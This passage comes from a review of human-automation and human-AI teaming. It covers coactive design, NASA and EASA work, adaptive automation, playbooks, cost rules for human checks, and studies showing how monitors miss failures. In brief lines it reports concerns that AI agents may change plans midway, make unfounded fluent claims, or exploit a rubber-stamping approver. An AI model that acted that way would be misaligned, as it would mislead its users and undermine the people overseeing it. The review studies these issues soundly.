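- *Observability.* Each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state, and what the other knows about the task and surroundings.
- *Predictability.* Each party's actions are predictable enough for the other to rely on them when planning.
- *Directability.* Each party can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

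Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named observability and directability as the two basic requirements. In coactive design, observability, predictability and directability apply in both directions, so a robot should also be able to direct the person, for instance by asking a question. Designers should provide only enough of each property to support the dependencies they have chosen, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

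A robot system that Terrence Fong built in 2001 combined observability, predictability and directability. The robot could steer round obstacles, but when it couldn't tell whether it could drive through one, it sent a picture to a person's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. The picture made the obstacle observable, the answer directed the robot, and the person could predict that the robot would ask before going ahead. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. Waymo's requests to its remote agents work similarly, so this kind of support doesn't require one person per machine.

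### An interdependence analysis, step by step

Johnson and colleagues tested their method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by the US military research agency DARPA. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot through disaster tasks, with a delay of at least half a second on the connection. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) analysed the part about picking up the hose in four steps:

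1. Split the task into subtasks, and list the knowledge, skills and abilities that each one takes.
2. For each subtask, rate whether the robot could do it reliably, unreliably, only in part or not at all. Do the same for the operator.
3. Rate whether the other party could help, and whether that help would be essential, would make success more likely, or would only save effort.
4. Choose which kinds of help to support, and work out what each party must therefore see and be able to change.

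The table applies these steps to four of the subtasks.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can help | What each must see | What each must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | The operator, easily | The robot, by sending video | Operator: the video. Robot: the hose's position | Operator: the position the robot has for the hose |
| Walk to it | The robot | The operator can show where the hose is, but can't help with balance because of the delay | Robot: where the hose is | Operator: the place to walk to, but not the robot's balance |
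| Position the hand | Either, but neither reliably | Each can help the other | Operator: which positions the arm can reach. Robot: the hose's latest position | Both: the position of the hand |
| Check the grasp | The operator | The robot, by sending data for a 3D view | Operator: hand and hose from several angles | Operator: the grasp, by correcting or repeating it |

Each row led to a design decision. Recognising a hose is easy for a person, so the team didn't write software for it. The operator dragged a virtual hose onto the real one in a 3D model, and the robot used the virtual hose's position to work out where to stand. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose drifted too, so the operator could see the error and drag the hose back. The operator couldn't help the robot balance, so the team put a lot of work into making the walking software reliable.

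To place the hand, the operator moved a virtual arm that turned red when the real arm couldn't reach the position. Operators used this method for 99% of arm commands in the five hose runs. They controlled the joints directly for the other 1%, and the team would have failed three of the five runs without that option.

The team also tried to automate the grasp and lift by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. This failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't check its own grasp and the operator could no longer check it either. The team then played the recording one step at a time and showed the operator each step in advance. This wasn't enough, because the operator could see a mistake coming but could only abort. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

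In the competition, the team ran 50 of these scripts over the five hose runs, and half the scripts needed no intervention. On average, the operator paused scripts nine times and made seven corrections per run. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

IHMC came first among 26 teams, scoring 52 points out of 60 to the runner-up's 39, although its robot fell 12 times. The result is weak evidence for coactive design, because the teams also differed in software and skill, and the winners were assessing their own method. The history of the scripts is more informative, because the robot and the task stayed the same while the ways the operator could take part changed, though the paper gives no failure rates for the earlier versions. The operator also had only one robot to look after, and the coordinator couldn't give four robots this much attention at once.

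### How NASA came to teaming

NASA came to teaming by asking whether an airliner could fly with one pilot instead of two. In *Human-Automation Teaming*, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues describe six experiments on the question. The early ones moved the second pilot's help to the ground, and the later ones gave more of it to automation.

In the first experiment, ten two-pilot crews handled diversions to other airports, both side by side and in separate places. The separated pilots became unsure who was flying and whether the other had entered a new altitude, questions that pilots in a shared cockpit can settle with a nod. NASA therefore gave the next 18 crews displays showing who was responsible for what, along with shared charts and video. When those displays were available, the pilots communicated more and shared more of the information that mattered for their decisions.

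But when a captain asked for help, the person on the ground stopped rerouting other aircraft. NASA concluded that ground operators should hand over their other flights before helping one in trouble. This is the fan-out problem again, because someone who can follow many aircraft can be a second pilot for only one. A third experiment, with 35 pilots, was more encouraging, as helpers who knew nothing about the flight beforehand did as well as those who had been following it.

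The fourth experiment added alerts and a program that recommended airports for diversions. The five dispatchers and five pilots liked it but didn't always understand its risk ratings. One couldn't tell whether it was putting weather, distance or time first, and so relied more on personal judgment. NASA responded to this kind of distrust by trying to make the automation behave more like a crew member, with three requirements based on how airlines train human crews to work together:

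- *Transparency.* The operator can understand what the automation is doing and why. (This includes reasons, so it covers explanation too.)
- *Two-way communication.* The operator and the automation can exchange information about goals, confidence and reasons in a shared language.
- *Operator-directed execution.* The operator makes the final decisions, but can delegate tasks through "plays", which are plans agreed in advance for particular kinds of event.

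In the fifth experiment, four dispatchers and two pilots each looked after about 30 aircraft, with and without these features. With them, the program showed how much weight it gave each factor. An operator who cared more about arrival time than about services at the airport could move a slider and get new recommendations. Participants preferred this version, and both their ratings and eye movements indicated a lower workload.

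The final experiment tested the tools in the cockpit with 12 airline pilots. The pilots also preferred the teaming version, but their ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust were no different with it. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that pilots reported a reduced workload.

NASA's model also leaves the person in charge. A dispatcher who watches 30 aircraft and approves each diversion is in most respects a supervisor. The teaming features let the dispatcher question a recommendation and get a different one, which is useful whether the role is called supervisor or teammate.

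### Cooperation and collaboration in European guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction in its guidance on AI. Level 1 covers AI that assists people. Level 2 covers what EASA calls human-AI teaming, in which systems make decisions automatically under human oversight. Level 2 is divided into cooperation (Level 2A) and collaboration (Level 2B).

In cooperation, as EASA defines it, the system helps the user achieve the user's own goal. It follows a division of tasks fixed in advance and gives the user feedback on its decisions and actions. In collaboration, the user and the system pursue a shared goal and can change the strategy and the division of tasks as they go. This requires shared situation awareness, so communication becomes essential.

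Cooperation and collaboration therefore call for different amounts of explanation. A cooperating flight planner could report that it has chosen an airport and entered the route. A collaborating planner would also need to report that its plan assumes a dry runway, and revise the plan if the pilots corrected that assumption. Only the collaborating planner adjusts to the pilots as a teammate would. Using the cooperating planner is closer to delegation, although EASA classes both as human-AI teaming.

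The latest version of the guidance, Proposed Issue 03, adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. EASA released it as a draft for a ten-week consultation. The draft still describes Level 2 in terms of cooperation and collaboration.

### Can a machine be a teammate with nothing at stake?

A common objection is that a machine can't be a teammate because it has no stake in the outcome and no self-awareness. If the ceiling collapses, the robot loses nothing it cares about. It also can't sense when it has reached its limits, as an exhausted firefighter might.

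Klein and colleagues conceded in 2004 that no automation, existing or on the horizon, could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make with each other. They hoped that some machines might eventually be team members in the way a young child or a novice can be, literal-minded and poor at anticipating what comes next. They also left open how a machine would detect that it was nearing the limit of its abilities.

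Defenders of teaming reply that whether a group is a team depends on how its members' work is coupled, not on what the members are like inside. Johnson and Vera compare playing the same piece of music as a solo and as a duet, where each player also has to coordinate with the other. Johnson and colleagues use the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The person depends on the dog to find a safe way, and the dog depends on the person to control where they go, but the dog can do its part without caring about the person's errand.

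This is a good answer to critics such as Shneiderman, who worry that the teammate idea leads designers to imitate people. But interdependence alone doesn't make a team. Johnson and colleagues also illustrate it with a train engine and a cargo car, which need each other to move goods but which nobody would call a team. The person and the dog are different because each can notice, anticipate and change what the other is doing. So the answer depends on the three properties as much as on interdependence.

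It also overlooks that having something at stake makes people more predictable. A firefighter who leaves a floor unsearched without telling anyone will have to answer for it, so colleagues can reasonably expect a warning. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared norms and accountability constrain human teammates in this way but constrain AI agents less. An agent may change its plan halfway through a task or make fluent claims with little evidence behind them. It may also behave differently from one week to the next because of an update, a new tool or something stored in its memory, so the understanding between a person and an agent may not last.

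Their paper is a theoretical commentary and doesn't measure how often this happens. But it turns the objection into one about predictability, which defenders of teaming already accept as a requirement. Designers can make a machine more predictable without giving it feelings. Klein and colleagues suggested limiting what an agent may do through explicit policies that people can change while it works. Operators would also need to know when an update has changed the agent's behaviour.

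### What the "team" label covers

Some practitioners would rather drop the argument over whether to call a system a tool or a teammate. Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023), in *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, call it "quite sterile" and propose the "sidekick", after characters such as Batman's butler Alfred. A sidekick does some of the work and makes the rest easier without getting in the hero's way. Their design advice is sensible, such as fitting the help to the user's workflow and letting the user switch it off. But they describe prototypes without comparing them with tools or teammates in tests, and two of the three worked for Aptima, the company that owns the trademark "Sidekick".

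The name does matter when people use studies of "teams" as evidence for teaming. For *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers in full. Judging by titles and abstracts, 74 of them had looked like direct evidence on people working with AI, but 36 of those were not. Some were theory or background, and others didn't make clear who had worked with whom. Four of 12 papers that had looked marginal were direct evidence.

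The papers also used the same words for different arrangements. In one, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with advice from an AI. In another, physicians and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. Both are relevant to human-AI teaming, but only the second can show how AI affects coordination among clinicians. Of the 27 papers about one person and one AI, 14 described their outcomes in terms such as teamwork or coordination. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output, and without that it's hard to tell what shared information people could use to coordinate.

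These figures don't show how common the problem is across the field, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose varied papers where comparisons were likely to go wrong. The arrangements were also hard to classify. One pair of coders agreed on 9 of 16 papers before resolving their differences, and another on 7 of 15. The audit mainly concerns coordination among several people, but one person and one machine can still be interdependent, as the hose task shows.

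Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, address more directly how the person and the machine share the work. They classified 54 experiments from 53 papers on human-AI teaming. In the largest group, with 18 experiments, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. In 22 experiments, including these 18, the work was sequential, with one party acting before the other could. Sequential work is enough for delegation but not for teaming in the stricter sense, which needs a continuing exchange. The other 32 experiments had that exchange, often in games such as *Overcooked*, where a person and an AI prepare meals together.

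Designers can work out from the task itself who needs whom, so the argument for designing around interdependence doesn't depend on these labels. The claim that teaming gives better results depends more on how studies use them. An experiment in which people accept or reject an AI's advice provides little evidence about a coordinator and a robot that keep changing each other's plans, even if the paper's title uses "team" for both arrangements.

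## The case for letting the role change during the work

The arguments for supervisors and for teammates mostly assume that the operator keeps one role for the whole job. At the collapsed apartment block, that would mean choosing the role before anyone knows what the robots will find. Suppose four robots search separate floors for two hours while the coordinator supervises. Then robot 3 detects tapping behind a wall, and the coordinator works closely with it for 20 minutes to find the source. Meanwhile, the other three robots need to operate without supervision. After that, it makes sense to supervise all four again.

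Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that designers need to decide who does what and when. Airline pilots usually control both the plane's course and its altitude during take-off. They may hand over altitude to the automation during the climb, often hand over both while cruising, and may take one back for the landing. If the roles couldn't change, the designer would have to assign each function to the pilots or the automation for the entire flight, and none of the four possible combinations would be practical.

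### Adaptive and adaptable automation

With adaptive automation, the system changes the division of work. With adaptable automation, the operator changes it. If the coordinator leaves three messages unanswered and the robots start choosing their own sectors, that's adaptive. If the coordinator presses a button that tells them to choose their own sectors, that's adaptable. (Older papers, including Inagaki's, often use "adaptive" for both.)

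Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, favour adaptable automation, in which the operator decides when to switch roles. This resembles the way people delegate to each other and keeps the final authority with a person. If the computer decides when to switch, it may decide wrongly, and the operator has to monitor the switching as well as the work.

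The case for adaptive automation is based on an argument by the engineer William Rouse, which Inagaki quotes, that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for arranging it. Anyone with enough time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help.

Some of the experiments that Inagaki reviews support letting the person decide when to automate a task, and others support letting the computer decide. In one from 1991, people managed resources more efficiently when they could choose when to automate another of their tasks. A 1994 experiment suggested that the computer should do the switching when workload may jump without warning. In another experiment, tired people were less likely to turn on automation even when they were supposed to use it.

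Sometimes there's no time for the operator to choose. If an engine fails during take-off, the pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop, and begin stopping. In other cases the operator has forgotten something. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a ground warning by climbing at full thrust, but they had left the speed brake out from their descent. Inagaki thinks retracting it automatically could have prevented the crash, since no pilot would want full thrust and the speed brake together.

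### What can trigger a change

Four kinds of change in the situation can justify a change of role:

- *Workload.* The system takes over routine tasks when the operator has too much to do. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined physiological and behavioural data to classify operators' workload, and used the result to trigger assistance.
- *Risk.* Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, recommend more human involvement as the possible harm grows. They would let AI act alone on simple, low-risk tasks, and have it criticise people's decisions on complex, high-risk ones. They classify tasks, but a corridor search can become a high-risk task when the ceiling cracks.
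- *Time pressure.* The Aegis naval combat system has a mode in which a person must press the fire button, and another in which the ship defends itself because a person might react too slowly.
- *A machine at its limits.* The machine asks a person for help, as Fong's robot and Waymo's cars do.

These triggers can conflict. Risk is a reason to involve the operator more, while workload and time pressure are reasons to involve the operator less, and a serious emergency is likely to bring all three at once. A designer therefore has to decide beforehand which takes priority.

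The system also has to detect that the situation has changed. The easiest way is to wait for a particular event, such as a fire alarm, but the same event may overwhelm one operator and barely trouble another. Measuring heart rate or pupil size accounts for these differences. But some people dislike being monitored, the sensors can react to brief fluctuations, and the measurement may come after the operator is already overloaded. A model of the operator could predict overload, but good models are hard to build.

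### When a human check is worth its cost

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They compare the expected value of each choice, using how often failures happen, how often the person and the machine miss them or raise false alarms, and what each outcome costs or gains. A simplified rule in the same spirit can help to decide whether a person should check a machine's decisions. A check pays when

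machine error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose a robot reports rooms as empty and is wrong 2% of the time. The coordinator would catch 60% of those errors by looking at the sensor readings. Missing a victim costs 1,000 units and each check costs 5. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) The expected benefit of a check is

0.02 × 0.60 × 1,000 = 12

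This is more than 5, so the coordinator should check. But if the coordinator is busy with another robot and would catch only 20% of the errors, the benefit is

0.02 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 4

The check is no longer worthwhile, although the robot is no more reliable than before. Checking breaks even when the operator catches 25% of failures, so it is crucial to know what share people actually catch when they monitor machines.

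The simplified rule leaves out false alarms, which Sheridan and Parasuraman include. Suppose the coordinator catches 60% of the errors but also wrongly rejects 5% of the correct reports, each time sending a crew to an empty room at a cost of 200. These false alarms cost an average of 0.98 × 0.05 × 200 = 9.8 per report. The net benefit falls from 12 to 2.2, so checking is no longer worthwhile.

This kind of calculation explains why the best role can change within an hour. Checks become more valuable if smoke raises the robot's error rate, and less valuable if a second emergency lowers the coordinator's catch rate. A clearer display or fewer robots per person could raise a low catch rate, which is an alternative to giving up on checks.

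### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman's best-known proposal for adaptable automation is the playbook. A sports captain can call a play by name because the team already knows what the play involves. In the playbook approach, the operator and the automation similarly share a model that breaks each task into smaller ones. Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning drone missions.

Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of a play called "Overfly target", in which a drone takes off, flies to a target and photographs it. An operator in a hurry can call the whole play and let the planning software work out the details. An operator who cares about the route can specify the flight to the target separately, or set every waypoint along it. The operator can therefore choose how much to specify each time without switching systems.

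Miller adds that an operator who delegates a task chooses its size, which resources the automation may use, and how much authority the automation has. Miller describes seven degrees of authority, from full to none. Most correspond to rungs on the ten-level ladder of automation, such as acting unless the operator steps in, or waiting for approval. An exception is "monitor", in which the operator plans and acts while the automation offers criticism.

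An operator can give the automation different degrees of authority over different parts of one play. For example, the coordinator could call "search the third floor" and give a robot full authority over its route, but require approval before it cuts through a wall. Miller acknowledged that existing playbooks didn't yet offer this choice. Their software generally made a plan within the operator's constraints and submitted it for approval.

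The playbook partly answers Rouse's argument, because calling a whole play takes little effort. But an overloaded operator will probably accept the default details, including ones that don't suit the situation. The playbook also changes the amount of supervision more than the role. An operator who sets every waypoint is closer to driving the drone than to being its teammate. For teaming, the automation would also have to respond with its own questions, warnings and suggestions while the play was running.

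In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), people directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, waypoints or both. The flexible interface, which offered both, improved performance. The game is much simpler than a real mission, but researchers have since put playbooks into more realistic systems, including a control station that Frost tested.

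### An adaptive agent in a simulated office

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) reports an experiment on adaptive automation with 50 people. Each played a computer game in which a person and an AI agent sort deliveries in an office. Only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could pick up the labels for them, so they had to cooperate. Either could answer the doorbell, but they missed a delivery if neither did so in time. The team earned five points for each completed folder or shelved book and one for each piece of trash.

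The researchers assigned ten people to each of five agents. Four had a fixed level of autonomy. When the doorbell rang while the agent was busy with something less important, for instance, they behaved as follows:

- *No autonomy.* It ignored the bell and kept working.
- *Low autonomy.* It asked the person what to do.
- *Moderate autonomy.* It suggested answering and waited for confirmation.
- *High autonomy.* It answered the door and told the person.

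The fifth agent switched between these levels. Its rules were based on how confident it was, how bad a failure would be, what the person seemed to be doing and could see, which of them was better at the task, and whether switching would require the person to do something different. For example, if it was confident about the colour, it delivered a label without asking; otherwise, it asked what to do.

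Teams with the adaptive agent scored an average of 220 points, compared with 197 to 211 for the fixed agents. The abstract says team performance was best with the adaptive agent, but the differences weren't statistically significant. With ten people per group and widely varying scores, the differences could easily be due to chance. Teams with the adaptive or the high-autonomy agent accepted significantly more deliveries than the other teams. Because the high-autonomy agent was fixed and had the same advantage, this is better evidence for letting an agent answer the door than for letting it change levels.

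People also rated the adaptive agent the most intelligent, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 2.1 to 2.6 for the others. Only the difference from the agent with no autonomy was clearly significant. They gave the adaptive agent about 18 commands per round, compared with 30 for the agent with no autonomy.

The players' reactions suggest a limit on what an agent should try to change. They mostly liked an agent that adjusted its own work, but disliked suggestions that they should change theirs. One player, already on the way to the doorbell, was annoyed when the agent asked for help with it. The high-autonomy agent only asked people to change what they were doing, and they answered just 15% of its requests. The interface caused some of the silence, since players missed messages while they were busy and had to switch from the keyboard to the mouse to reply. But a teammate needs to be able to influence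 its partner, which this agent mostly couldn't do.

### An agent that allocates moral decisions

Verhagen tested a combination of adaptive and adaptable automation, in which an agent decided who should make each moral decision and the person could overrule the agent. The 72 participants supervised a simulated firefighting robot as it searched a burning office building for victims. The decisions included whether to put out a fire or evacuate a victim first, and whether to send firefighters in to rescue someone.

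The robot predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. It made the less sensitive decisions itself and gave the others to the participant. Verhagen based the predictions on a survey of 54 people, using features that expert firefighters considered important. For rescuing a critically injured victim far from the source of the fire, when the temperature was above the safety limit, the formula was

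moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes the building can still resist collapse

With 40 minutes left, the sensitivity is 4.47. With 20 minutes left, it's 5.47.

Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. The less autonomous one handed over decisions above 3.5, and the more autonomous one only those above 5.0. With 40 minutes left, the first would ask the participant about the rescue and the second would decide by itself. With 20 minutes left, both would ask. The survey suggested that people's discomfort with a machine deciding began at about 4.2, between the two thresholds.

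Participants also received one of three kinds of explanation. In the basic version, the robot described the situation and the options, gave its sensitivity score, and said who would decide. The second version added how much each feature had contributed to the score. The third instead added the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous robot, seeing it as more ethical and sincere, and they agreed more with how it divided the decisions. They trusted the competence of both versions about equally. The explanations made no clear difference to trust, but people who saw the possible consequences took more decisions away from the robot. With the more autonomous robot, they did this more often as the decisions became more sensitive.

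Verhagen also measured "meaningful human control", a score based on the weakest of several measures, such as how well participants understood the situation and how responsible they felt. It averaged 51% with the less autonomous robot and 47% with the more autonomous one. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which required participants to take over decisions rated 4.2 to 5.0 from the more autonomous robot. They did so only 27% of the time, whereas the less autonomous robot gave them those decisions automatically.

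The preference data give only limited support to Verhagen's conclusion that people prefer more involvement to more autonomy. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed how the two robots differed, even though one gave people 71% of the decisions and the other gave them 19%. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 the more autonomous one, and 5 had no preference. The participants' behaviour is better evidence, since they overruled the more autonomous robot more often.

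### Five roles for people who use AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five operator roles, rather than two, for work with AI agents that browse the web, write code and prepare documents. The roles are ordered from the least autonomous agent to the most.

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request and may suggest actions | Plans and directs the work |
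| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's tasks |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Gives feedback, requests changes or pauses the agent |
| Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs permission | Approves or rejects actions and supplies things such as passwords |
| Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

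"Operator" here means only a user who directs the work, which is narrower than the usual meaning. The collaborator is closest to a teammate. The approver and observer are kinds of supervisor, though an observer can only stop the agent, not correct it.

The names can be confusing because some schemes describe the AI's role instead of the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scheme in which the "consultant" is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use the term for the user when the agent leads.

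Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the same agent, with the same tools, handles the request at each of five levels of autonomy. A user acting as a collaborator might analyse the data while the agent summarises reports, whereas one acting as an approver might do little more than confirm the format of the finished report.

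Feng and colleagues discuss the choice of the user's role mainly as one for developers, but their levels could also be used to change roles during a task. For example, a user could be an approver while the agent gathers sources and a collaborator once the analysis begins. They also propose that outside bodies certify an agent's maximum autonomy, and the user's role could still vary within that limit. Companies could also use the levels in their own rules. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five roles and pairs greater autonomy with stricter governance.

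The approver's role has a weakness that Feng and colleagues call "rubber stamping". A user who has approved 50 harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. In the expected-value rule, the share of errors caught then falls towards zero, while each check still takes time. Feng and colleagues also worry that an agent with its own goals could exploit a user who has stopped paying attention.

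### Who is in charge after a switch?

Changing roles can leave the operator unsure who is in charge. They may think a robot is waiting for approval when it has already switched to acting alone. This could easily happen, since nearly half the participants in Verhagen's experiment missed a large difference between two robots whose thresholds stayed fixed during each task.

Adaptable automation reduces the problem, because operators who make a change themselves know about it at the time. But they can later forget it, as the pilots near Cali did after extending the speed brake.

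van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, list confusion about who is in control as a disadvantage of their own design for uncrewed naval vessels. They first showed two naval experts one interface where people chose among proposed tasks and another where the system acted on goals that people had set. Neither was best in every situation. They then combined the two, and a further two experts also preferred different levels of automation for different steps of a decision. Four experts are too few to show that the design works, but its safeguards are sensible. The display shows whether an action needs approval and how long the operator has to veto it. Before the mission, the crew can also lock critical tasks so that they always need human approval.

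The design's "human-approved" mode undermines that last safeguard because it lets the system act either after explicit approval or when the time for a veto runs out. An operator who is looking at another vessel could "approve" an action by doing nothing, as in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with armed drones. A locked task should require explicit approval.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, suggest that people and AI can adapt their roles as the situation develops, but that people should keep the power to set the fundamental goals and make critical decisions. This makes it clear who has the final say, provided that someone has defined in advance which decisions are critical. Even with this rule, the display has to show the coordinator which robot is waiting for an answer.

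## Whether people who monitor machines notice failures

Supervisors can't step in if they don't notice a failure, however much authority they have. In the earlier example, checking a robot's room reports broke even only if the coordinator caught 25% of its errors, so the case for supervision depends on what share of errors people catch. Much of the research concerns the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only watch automation lose awareness and skill.

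### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem, mostly in industrial control rooms. Bainbridge argues that designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as possible. The operator is left to do whatever couldn't be automated, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. With the routine work gone, the operator intervenes only in the rarest and hardest cases, usually when something has gone wrong with the plant. The operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average, but has had little recent practice.

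One of four things that can go wrong for this operator is a lapse in vigilance. Bainbridge cites research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, note that attention in radar and sonar studies usually declined only after much longer, such as two hours. Employers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they have to look at the instruments, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

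Even an alert operator can trust a machine too much. Bainbridge expects operators to stop monitoring effectively once a machine has worked acceptably for a long time. If the coordinator's robots have correctly reported 200 empty rooms, the coordinator may be tempted to accept the next report without checking the sensor readings. That is over-reliance if the report is wrong, but it's also a fairly sensible way for a busy person to divide attention, which probably makes the habit hard to break.

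The operator can also lack current knowledge of the situation. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who is monitoring a machine and has to take over at once does not have this time to prepare and must act on very little information.

Finally, operators lose their manual control skills when they only monitor. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. After months of only watching, an expert may perform like a beginner and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from clumsy control. Many of the operators who monitored automated plants in Bainbridge's day had once run them by hand. She reported a concern that these plants were relying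 on skills that later generations of operators would never acquire.

Poor vigilance and misplaced trust stop people from noticing a failure, while lost skill mainly hurts their response to it. An out-of-date understanding of the situation causes both problems.

Bainbridge also thought that part of the human monitor's job was impossible in principle. A company installs a computer because the computer makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so the person can't verify each step in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. It's unclear why human judgement should be good enough for that if it wasn't good enough to make the decision.

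This argument is strongest when the person and the machine have the same information, but often they don't. The coordinator may have learned from an engineer that a floor is unsafe, and doesn't need to understand how a robot plans its route to see that it is heading there.

### Air traffic controllers as monitors

Around 2000, two simulations tested what happens when skilled people stop doing a job and only watch it. Both were prompted by Free Flight, a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Air traffic controllers would have given fewer instructions and done more monitoring.

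In an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), 18 controllers worked with simulated air traffic, both in an active role and as monitors. In the active role, they looked for aircraft that were going to come too close together and gave instructions to prevent it. As monitors, they only clicked a button when they spotted such a conflict. They performed each role in moderate traffic, averaging 11 aircraft, and in dense traffic, averaging 17. The researchers used the same traffic patterns for both roles but disguised them by rotating the map and changing the call signs. The detailed figures come from *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a set of notes on the experiment, which lists 14 controllers, not 18.

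The controllers missed 65% of conflicts in dense traffic and 15% in moderate traffic. Their role made no significant difference to how many they missed, but it affected how early they noticed the conflicts they caught. They flagged these an average of 251 seconds ahead when in control and 197 seconds ahead when monitoring. The whole delay came from dense traffic, where monitors took 118 seconds longer. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers almost 16 nautical miles in that time, and controllers normally have to keep cruising aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart.

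So monitors noticed trouble later, but the amount of traffic mattered far more for whether they noticed it at all. If the coordinator's catch rates were the same as these controllers', the expected benefit of checking a room report would be

- moderate traffic: 0.02 × 0.85 × 1,000 = 17
- dense traffic: 0.02 × 0.35 × 1,000 = 7

Both are above the cost of 5, but the second is only slightly above it. This is a problem for the argument that one supervisor can look after many machines, because each extra machine makes the traffic denser.

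The experiment is limited as evidence about supervising machines. The controllers were watching aircraft whose pilots were responsible for separation, not an automatic system. They also weren't used to traffic without fixed routes, and Metzger and Parasuraman thought that experience might reduce the delay. If the warning times include only the conflicts that controllers spotted, the times for dense traffic cover only about a third of the conflicts.

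A simulation by Willems and Truitt for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) measured awareness more directly. Sixteen controllers from 12 centres each worked four half-hour scenarios, two as a controller and two as a monitor. An aircraft entered the airspace about every two minutes in the lighter scenarios and about every minute in the heavier ones.

The researchers phoned the controllers during each scenario, asked about the traffic and timed the answers. The controllers could still see their screens, so a slow answer suggested that they had to search for the information. When they were monitoring heavy traffic, they took about twice as long to answer questions about the present situation as in the other three conditions. They showed no such delay on questions about the future. At the end of each scenario, the controllers put the aircraft labels back where they had last seen them,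 and they placed more correctly after controlling traffic than after monitoring it.

The controllers didn't notice this loss. They rated their situation awareness about the same in both roles and found monitoring less work. A supervisor who feels fully aware has no reason to ask for help or slow the machines down. When an employer asks whether they could handle one more vehicle, supervisors may therefore confidently but mistakenly say they could.

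The FAA simulation can't show whether monitors miss failures, because the aircraft in the monitoring scenarios avoided each other and there were no failures to catch. It is more useful for explaining why monitoring causes problems. In both experiments, monitoring did the clearest harm in heavy traffic, whereas boredom should do the most harm when little is happening. This suggests that the main problem was an out-of-date understanding of the traffic rather than poor vigilance.

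### The more automation, the harder the fall

Both air traffic experiments compared doing a task with watching it done, but automation can also vary in how much of a task it does. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends the idea that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps while the automation works but makes matters worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by three of them and another colleague, which covered 18 experiments.

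Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it was at a higher level on the ladder or if it also covered later stages of the task, such as choosing what to do. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each one and measured how well the rankings agreed. Leaving out ties, the formula for this measure, Kendall's tau, is

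tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment tests three systems, A, B and C, ordered from least to most automated, and operators perform worst with A, better with C and best with B. The pairs A–B and A–C are in the same order on both rankings, but B–C is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Tau would be 1 if performance always improved with more automation, and −1 if it always got worse.

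| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the operator took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operators' ratings of their workload | 12 | −0.24 |
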